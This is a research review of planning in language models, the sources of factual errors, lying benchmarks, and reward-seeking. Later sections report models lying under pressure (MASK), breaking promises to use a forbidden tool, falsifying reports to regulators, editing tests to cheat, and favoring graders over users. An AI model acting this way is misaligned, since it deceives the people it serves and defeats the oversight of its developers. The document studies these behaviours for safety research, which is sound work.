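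Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their tool may have missed the features in the other half, or Haiku may not always plan. The experiment therefore shows that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

### The same test in open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku, so several groups have looked for planning in models with public weights. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) define criteria for planning. A feature counts as part of a plan if it directly raises the probability of a later word, and suppressing it early removes that word, changes the next token, and changes at least one token in between. If the feature matters only immediately before the word appears, they call it improvisation.

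The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B responded to the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed the whole test. Features for sounds such as "et" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined to produce "habit" only when the model reached the last word. The model produced a rhyme that fits its line well, apparently without planning it.

The same model did plan in some programming problems. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which requires a comma followed by a sorting rule containing the index 1. Features for that "1" were active before the model wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Of 60 problems that the model could solve, the researchers identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the results for the rest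 were unclear.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used a simpler intervention on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For example, they took the average activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". Multiplying this difference by 1.5 and adding it to the activity at a single token steers the model from rhyming with "sick" to rhyming with "pain". Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, though less well in those that rhymed worst. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

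To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model finish what remained. For instance, after a line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" more often than chance without seeing the first line, the remaining words must make the rhyme more likely. All the models beat chance on this test, and lines written under steering led toward the new rhyme about as well as unsteered lines led toward the old one.

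Hanna and Ameisen got a less favorable result with five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this consistently. Switching off its features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening the same kind of features in the 4B and 8B models corrected many of their errors.

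In couplets, though, the Qwen3 models planned forward but hardly backward. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the two larger models switched to a new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. But the words they wrote before the rhyme did not make it any easier to reach than the original words did. The models mostly seemed to write the second line without preparing for the rhyme until features for "near the end of a line" became active. These features caused attention to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

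### Where the rhyme is stored and where the model reads it

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probes with interventions in 14 models from three families. Their probes predicted the rhyme from activity at the newline, and this signal grew stronger with model size in all three families. In ordinary prose, similar probes predicted a token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies did, so the rhyme signal was specific to the task.

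They then ran each model on two versions of a first line, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". While the model continued the first version, they replaced its activity at one token with the activity from the second. If the model relies on that token, the poem should switch to the second version's rhyme, as when "and hoped that" continued with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table gives the percentage of completions that switched when they replaced the activity in all layers at once.

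| Model | Replaced at last word | Replaced at newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma 3 27B depended on the newline for the rhyme. The other models continued to depend on the last word of the first line, even though a probe could also detect the rhyme at the newline in the largest Qwen and Llama models. A researcher who had only the probe results would have concluded that all of these models planned the rhyme at the newline.

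In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moved from the last word to the newline at around layer 30. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 copied most of it. Changing what these heads copied switched the rhyme in 57 percent of completions, compared with 63 percent when Ma and Rui replaced the newline's entire activity at the best single layer. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect. These figures are rough because they come from only five pairs of first lines, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is too large for the small sample to explain.

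### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from where researchers intervene. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme even for a model that improvises the second line, so changing "pain" to "sick" in the prompt would change the sound that the second line ends on. Steering at the last word therefore does not by itself show that a model has represented a future word. Steering at the newline is stronger evidence, because the newline has no sound of its own and can carry a rhyme only if the model has stored one there.

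The target of the intervention also matters. Lindsey and colleagues changed features for whole words, and a line that must end in "rabbit" needs a lot of preparation. Hanna and Ameisen changed features in Qwen3 that represented separate sounds, such as a vowel and a final consonant. Many words rhyme with "-ayed", so a model can write almost any line and still find one that fits at the end.

Maar and colleagues also measured backward planning differently from Hanna and Ameisen, which may be why they disagree about Qwen3. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording of the second line could suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering while the model chose its last word. The steering may have influenced the rhyme so strongly that a small effect from the wording was hard to detect. Their method for finding rhyme features also missed some, so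 the intervention may have changed only part of the model's representation.

A late choice can look like an early one, depending on when it is measured. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the suppress-and-inject experiment on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one prompt, the model only had to add the last word after "And found a hidden passage". Injecting "around" at the final token raised its probability from about 5 in 100 million to 46 percent, while injecting it anywhere earlier did almost nothing. The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the Haiku result. A correction in July 2026 explains that the newline has no causal effect in these models and that the effective token is the last one before the rhyme. Intervening at that token can determine the rhyming word, but the model has no words left to write that could lead up to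 it.

Any of these methods can also insert a signal that the model would not normally produce. For example, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the new rhyme's features by seven. Ma and Rui's replacements are more natural because they came from real runs of the same model, but they say further tests are needed to show that Gemma 3 27B reads the newline without intervention.

Differences in method can't fully explain why results vary between models. Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui used different interventions, and both found an effect at the newline in Gemma 3 27B but little or none in Qwen3 and Llama. Ma and Rui also confirmed the pattern in the largest model of each family using a version of Maar and colleagues' steering. Size alone doesn't produce the effect, since Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B. Models seem to have learned different ways to rhyme, some of which need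 little planning.

### What pretraining contributes

Next-token training gives a model only a weak incentive to plan. A model that predicts "accountant" in advance can better predict the "an" before it. But Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model fails to do this during pretraining, its loss on "an" is only slightly higher, and the training text then supplies "an" anyway. They suggest that models learn to plan only after they have run out of easier ways to reduce the loss, and that reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own output, may put more pressure on it to plan.

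Base models can plan to some extent. In Maar and colleagues' tests, steering worked in both base and instruction-tuned models, though the tuned versions rhymed more consistently and scored higher on most measures of planning. Nainani and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 2B the 24 programming problems on which the tuned version had clearly planned or improvised. The base version solved all 11 problems where the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 where it had planned.

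One of the base model's failures came from having two plans. Asked to compute a tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, the model had features for the "2" in the correct formula and for a minus sign from a wrong one, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, it wrote the correct formula. A model can therefore give a false answer because it planned toward one, even when it also represented part of the right answer. However, the problems that involved planning may have been harder, and the researchers had selected all of them because the tuned version could solve them.

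### An agent with a place to reach

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a goal that a model must take actions to reach, unlike a rhyme, which is a goal about the model's own next words. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, a text map of a maze and had it move one square at a time toward a marked goal, thinking before each move. They used a search algorithm to find the shortest routes, so they could check every move against them.

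The agent made an optimal move 97 percent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79 percent of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests the agent was responding to the goal rather than following habits such as moving right. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

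The model also went after useless keys. In mazes with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress this association in favor of the stated goal. If so, this is a mild failure of goal control that comes from training text. However, the prompt also explained how keys and doors work, which may have made the key seem relevant.

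The researchers trained probes to label each square of the maze from the model's activity just before it began reasoning. The probes labeled about 70 percent of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but they located walls poorly. The researchers call the result a cognitive map. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on this decoded map, so some errors may come from an inaccurate map rather than from losing track of the goal.

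This evidence is weaker than it looks. If the decoded map guided the agent, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the real maze. But averaged over grid sizes, 82.5 percent of its moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9 percent in the real maze. Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to the probe, which could output only one square for the goal when the model's representation was spread over several. Allowing several possible positions made the moves fit the decoded map better than the real maze, but it also made more moves count as optimal.

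Another probe predicted the next ten moves at once. Before the model did any thinking, the probe got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time and the first five moves all right 7.3 percent of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1 percent of the time, but this is a weak baseline because routes often continue in the same direction. After the model's thinking, the probe's accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5 percent, but it became worse at sequences of five or more. Accuracy at reading the map from the model also fell, from 75 to 60 percent. Thinking seems to shift the model's activity from the layout of the maze to the next step. This does the agent little harm, since the maze is still in the prompt and the agent receives an updated map before each move.

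The grid-world study did not meet the causal half of the standard. The researchers replaced activity from one maze with activity from another in which the agent or goal had moved, so that the right action was different. Replacing activity in a single layer never changed the agent's action in 456 attempts. The information that guides the agent may be spread over many layers, and a single-layer test would then miss it. Replacing activity in every layer did change the action, but when the replaced tokens are the maze itself, this is close to giving the model a different prompt. Probes can decode the maps and plans, but nobody has yet shown that the agent uses them.

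### Vectors that carry a task

Experiments on simple tasks have produced much stronger causal evidence. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave base models lists of examples, such as words paired with their opposites, from which a model can infer the task without an instruction. They looked for anything inside the model that represented "give the opposite" separately from the words in the list.

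"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" scrambled the answers in lists of examples so that the examples no longer showed a task. It then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with that head's average output on unscrambled lists, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. A small number of heads produced most of the increase. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is that task's function vector.

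Adding this vector to a middle layer made a model perform the task on a single word, with no examples or instructions. Across six tasks, it raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, and that of Llama 2 70B from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These figures include only words that the models got right when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to complete "When I think of the word X, it usually means", it produced the opposite of X 68 percent of the time with the vector and almost never without it.

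A function vector represents a task in a form that researchers can move from one context to another, and it exists after pretraining alone. Todd and colleagues could often decode typical answer words from a vector, but those words did not contain enough information to rebuild it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) measures the gap between how well function vectors steer a model and how well they can be decoded, across several models and tasks. Probes can therefore miss a representation that controls the output, as well as find one that does not.

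In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), Li, Campbell and colleagues investigated how long such a representation lasts. In pretrained Gemma 3 models, a probe could identify the task from almost any token after the first example. But activity that could make the model perform the task in a new context appeared almost only at the colon just before an answer. It then disappeared and re-formed before the next answer.

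When the prompt called for several different tasks in a row, transferring the activity at the colon usually produced only the first answer correctly. Representations of the later tasks began to form at the commas before their answers. In two counting tasks, the transfer recovered less than half the accuracy the models had with examples in the prompt. These experiments moved activity at only one token and one layer, so they would miss a representation spread more widely. The tasks were also much simpler than an agent's.

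### From a planned rhyme to a lasting goal

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline, whereas an agent in the goal-drift experiments had to pursue its goal through dozens of decisions, with new information at each one. A lasting goal should also lead to different steps when circumstances change, which is not true of a planned word because it needs no revision.

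The Haiku experiment gives weak evidence that the model was aiming to rhyme, and not only to reach a particular word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku rhymed with a different word. But "habit" was already active, so suppressing the first candidate may simply have let the second take its place. When they injected "green", Haiku wrote a line that led smoothly to that word, which didn't rhyme. The injection changed the plan and Haiku didn't restore the rhyme, although the injection may have been too strong for any such correction to show.

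Researchers have also found no sign so far of a general planner that could serve any goal. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhymes in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for completing couplets. They conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, for tasks that are common in the training text or that affect the loss most.

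A model can keep pursuing a goal without a lasting internal representation of it, because the goal remains in the prompt. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the model rebuilds its task state from the text whenever it needs one. If so, it can act consistently as long as the text keeps producing the same state. This might also help explain goal drift, since a history full of a different behavior could lead the model to rebuild a different task, but none of these studies tested that. To show that a model holds a goal of its own across a long task, researchers would have to change an internal representation once, leave the written goal in place, and find that the model's later choices served the new goal in situations it had not encountered before.

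## Experiments that separate the explanations

Suppose an assistant drafting a press release writes that the US poverty rate was below 5 percent in 2020, when it was actually 11.4 percent. The error alone doesn't reveal its cause, but each possible explanation predicts a different response when researchers ask the model again under other conditions.

| Explanation | Observation that would favor it |
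|---|---|
| The weights lack the fact | The model also gets it wrong when asked directly, in any wording |
| The weights hold the fact, but the model misapplies it | The model is right when asked directly and wrong when the prompt contains a misleading association, even with no reason to mislead |
| Deliberate falsehood | The model is right when asked directly and wrong when the prompt gives it a reason to mislead |
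| Random inconsistency | The answer changes from one run of the same prompt to the next |
| Consistent pursuit of another goal | The same error recurs, and it changes when the model comes to believe that something else would serve that goal |

The explanations can overlap, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

### A missing fact or a misapplied one

Hu and colleagues' theory describes how common associations can outweigh a constraint in the prompt. They built a test called TrapQA to look for misapplied facts. For most of its questions, they paired scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles. Gemini then wrote a description that fits both people and added one fact that rules out one of them. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize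 in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, so the answer is Witten.

The researchers asked in separate conversations whether Einstein won that prize and whether Witten did. A model that answers both correctly but chooses Einstein seems to have the facts but misapply them. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on 2,925 such questions, without web search.

| Model | Thinking | All questions | Both facts right when asked separately | At least one fact wrong |
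|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.1 | 2.6 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8 | 7.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3 | 6.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9 | 19.0 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2 | 2.6 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | none | 37.2 | 34.5 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6 | 6.0 | 27.9 |

In six of the eight rows, more than half of the errors were on questions where the model got both facts right. But these figures probably overstate what the models knew, because the separate questions have yes-or-no answers. A model that knows one fact and guesses the other will get both right about half the time and only one right the rest of the time.

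With high thinking, Claude made 66 errors when it had both facts right and 107 when it had one right, so lucky guesses could account for all 66. With low thinking, it made 424 errors when it had both facts right and 266 when it had one right. If errors are equally common after lucky and unlucky guesses, lucky guesses leave more than 150 of the 424 errors unexplained.

When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model had an error rate above 3.4 percent, and six of the eight settings produced no errors. The models can therefore compare two profiles when they have them. However, this result does not show whether errors made without the profiles come from missing facts or misapplied ones, since a profile in the prompt would correct either problem.

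Hu and colleagues tried to detect Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers with three standard measures of uncertainty, including disagreement between repeated answers. The AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The model was hardly less certain when it was wrong, so its errors don't look like random inconsistency.

TrapQA also has 500 questions about everyday decisions, similar to asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, which is a goal-control failure because the car has to be there. In one test question, a payroll office scans receipts and a toll agency requires the original for a refund. The user should give payroll a copy, but a model chose the original.

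Gemini got 3.6 percent of these questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8 percent, Claude 16.2 percent and DeepSeek with thinking turned off 36.4 percent. Missing knowledge probably didn't cause the errors, since the prompts contain the deciding details and the rest is common sense. But a model could also get a question wrong by interpreting a very short scenario differently. Asking the same question about a car wash 5 kilometers away would show whether the short distance causes the errors.

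### When a common pattern wins

Hu and colleagues explain both kinds of error with two hidden choices. The model picks out a key, which is a cue in the prompt, and a task, which is a way of using that cue. In the car-wash question, the key "50 meters" goes with choosing transport by distance, and the key "car wash" goes with getting the car there. The probability of an answer y to a prompt z is an average over all pairs of a key k and a task t:

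P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) × P(y | z, k, t)

Let π(k, t) be how often a key and task occur together in the pretraining text. The theorem compares a misleading pair (kₛ, tₛ) with the correct pair (k*, t*). If each pair leads to its own answer with equal confidence, the result is approximately

P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≥ π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k*, t*)

If the distance pattern is nine times as common in the training text as the car-wash pattern, the model should recommend walking at least nine times as often as driving.

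This assumes that the prompt does not shift the odds between the two keys, or between the two tasks. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a prompt are the earlier odds multiplied by the strength of the prompt's evidence, and the assumption sets that multiplier to one. A model that satisfies it ignores any evidence in the prompt about which to choose, so the more common pattern wins almost by definition. If the rest of the prompt favored the car-wash reading by 20 to 1, the odds would instead be 20 to 9 in favor of driving.

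Hu and colleagues intend the assumption for cues that rarely occur together in training text, so the model has had no chance to learn which one matters. They also give a weaker version, in which the prompt can raise or lower the weight of each pair by up to a factor of B. The misleading pattern then outweighs the correct one if it is more than B² times as common, or over 100 times as common when B = 10. This version is more plausible, but TrapQA does not test it because Hu and colleagues measured neither B nor the frequencies. The proof of the main theorem also omits a factor that depends on how often each key occurs with other tasks, and this factor can be small enough to reverse the result.

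A rough check on frequency went against the simplest form of the theory. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61 percent of questions, judging by Wikipedia page views, page length and links, yet every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that the misleading association is more specific, such as a link between a person and a prize. Models may also have learned more about famous people and so rule them out more easily. In all eight settings, errors were more common when the model lacked the fact about the wrong scientist than when it lacked the fact about the right one.

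### Mistakes and lies

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement one believes to be false, intending the listener to accept it. The test has 1,500 examples, each with a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement or a grant proposal. Separately, the researchers ask about the same fact three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.

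A second language model extracts the claim from the pressured reply, and a program records a lie if that claim differs from the model's belief. A model that consistently puts the poverty rate at 4 percent is inaccurate, but it isn't lying when it repeats that figure in a press release. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the system prompt states the true facts in one group of examples, so these need no questions about belief. They resemble the example of the used-car seller with a repair record in the prompt.

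Among ten leading models of the time, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 45 percent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to lie more often (rank correlation 0.60). Missing knowledge therefore cannot explain these falsehoods. When Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86 percent of the time.

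Some later models do much better. The forum post *Smarter models lie less* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking avoided lying in 95 percent of examples. The leaderboard score is one minus the lying rate, so a model can also raise it by evading the question or by answering the neutral questions inconsistently. According to the post, capable models may also recognize fictional scenarios and be honest only in those.

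MASK counts a false statement as intentional without measuring intent, because Ren and colleagues chose situations in which the statement would plausibly mislead someone. TrapQA has much the same design. Both test whether a model that states a fact correctly when asked about it alone will contradict it in a longer prompt. Ren and colleagues call this contradiction a lie, and Hu and colleagues call it a misapplied fact. The tests use different prompts, but neither measures what the model represented while it wrote the false answer.

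Some pressure prompts ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A model could do this by inferring the author's views, as models did on TruthfulQA when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. Ren and colleagues report that models acknowledged their lies when asked about them afterward. This doesn't establish intent, because a model that knows the fact can recognize a false statement in any transcript, regardless of who wrote it or why. A better test of intent would remove only the reason to mislead from the pressure prompt and measure whether the false statements disappear.

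### Consistent and inconsistent errors

To find out whether errors are random, researchers have to run the same prompt many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took at least 30 samples of most questions and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much individual results differ from that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, while one that picks a different option each time has mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

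On a coding task with a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. If each run scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a share p of runs pass, the average squared error is 1 − p. That error is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p. A model that fails one run in ten therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and a model that always fails has one of 0. For tasks with many tests, the researchers sum the variance and the error separately across tests before dividing. For multiple-choice questions, they use a version based on KL divergence.

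They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became less consistent as models thought longer or took more actions. Models usually think longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Errors were less consistent among answers with more thinking than the median for that question, although accuracy was similar.

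The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions, but their errors tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small Transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. Bias and variance were both lower in larger models, but bias fell faster. They interpret this as models learning the right objective sooner than they learn to follow it over many steps.

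Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. But an agent often cannot average its actions, because it may be unable to take back an email it has sent or restore a file it has deleted.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the share of error due to variance is a poor measure of danger. If variance is 0.001 and bias is 0.000001, nearly all the error comes from variance, but there is hardly any error. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. In the discussion of the post, members of the research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word and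 that they had overstated some implications, but they defended the result on task length as extremely robust.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also questions that result. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one. The more varied errors would then come from the questions, and would not show that thinking longer makes a model less consistent.

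The consistency of a model's errors also doesn't establish whether its goals are consistent. A model that always repeats a common myth has a large bias, but it may only be reproducing its training text. A model that has the goal of hiding a mistake could give a different excuse in every run, which would look like variance even though its goal never changed. The tasks also didn't test what happens when training rewards the wrong behavior. Hägele and colleagues saw no serious problem of that kind in their tasks, and they expect that where one exists, consistent errors will become dominant as models improve.

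### Learning the wrong goal

Training can also produce a wrong goal when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term in its title for systems that competently pursue an undesired goal that gave good results in training but gives bad results in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent rewarded only for collecting a coin. The coin was at the end of the level during training, so the agent learned to go to the end of the level, and it still goes to the end if someone moves the coin.

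The same paper contrasts this with goal misspecification, in which the reward fails to capture what the developers want. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds a contrast with capability misgeneralization, in which an agent acts incompetently in a new setting, for example by getting stuck against a wall. Better planning would help an agent that gets stuck, but it could make an agent with the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively.

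In the game, researchers can separate the two goals by moving the coin. It is harder to separate what a language model's developers want from what its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the behavior the developers want, a model that serves the developers and a model that seeks reward will act alike.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated these motives by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one way of writing a loop in code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so a model can't just imitate an example. The measure is

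grader gap = rate(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − rate(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

where "rate" is how often the model's code has feature f. If the first copy uses f in 80 percent of programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. The second preference is necessary because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too. The researchers used training instead of a prompt because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt or recognize it as a test.

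They applied the method to models from four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, models from later stages favored the grader more, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps within pairs that did not include the grader changed much less.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a similar experiment on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise, in percent.

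| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

The late model broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task as it did before the researchers gave it any new beliefs. The large gap therefore came from the copy that believed honesty would be rewarded, which became much more honest. Both sets of documents made the early model break its promise less often, probably because they made honesty more prominent. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators, the gap was again small for the early model and large for the late one.

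### What the grader experiment leaves open

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. It was less reliable for the version trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three other coding tests. The researchers think this version had not learned its role well.

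They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until the models cheated by editing the tests. On one style feature, the average grader gap was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points. The models that had learned to exploit their graders were more sensitive to beliefs about graders, even on a harmless matter of style.

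Better absorption of the documents probably does not explain why later stages of o3 have larger gaps, because it should also have enlarged the gaps that did not involve the grader, and these changed little. Differences in how believable the documents were can't easily explain the change either, since the stages learned from the same documents, though such differences could favor the grader in any single comparison. The evidence still comes from one training run, and the fine-tuning may have changed the models in ways the researchers did not measure. Finding no gap in another model could mean that the model does not seek reward or that fine-tuning did not instill the new beliefs.

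The experiment also does not show why the model favors the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect another goal, and both would count as reward-seeking under this measure. The motive could belong to either the assistant character or the network itself. The result is also not necessarily goal misgeneralization. If the graders in training checked only whether the code worked, they may have rewarded broken promises directly, which would be a fault in the reward.

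The early o3 model had already had some reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show what pretraining contributed. A commenter on the forum version of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* suggests that pretraining supplies the concepts of tests, graders and success criteria, and that reinforcement learning strengthens them when they help earn reward. Researchers could test this by running the experiment on the base model and by suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader during later training.
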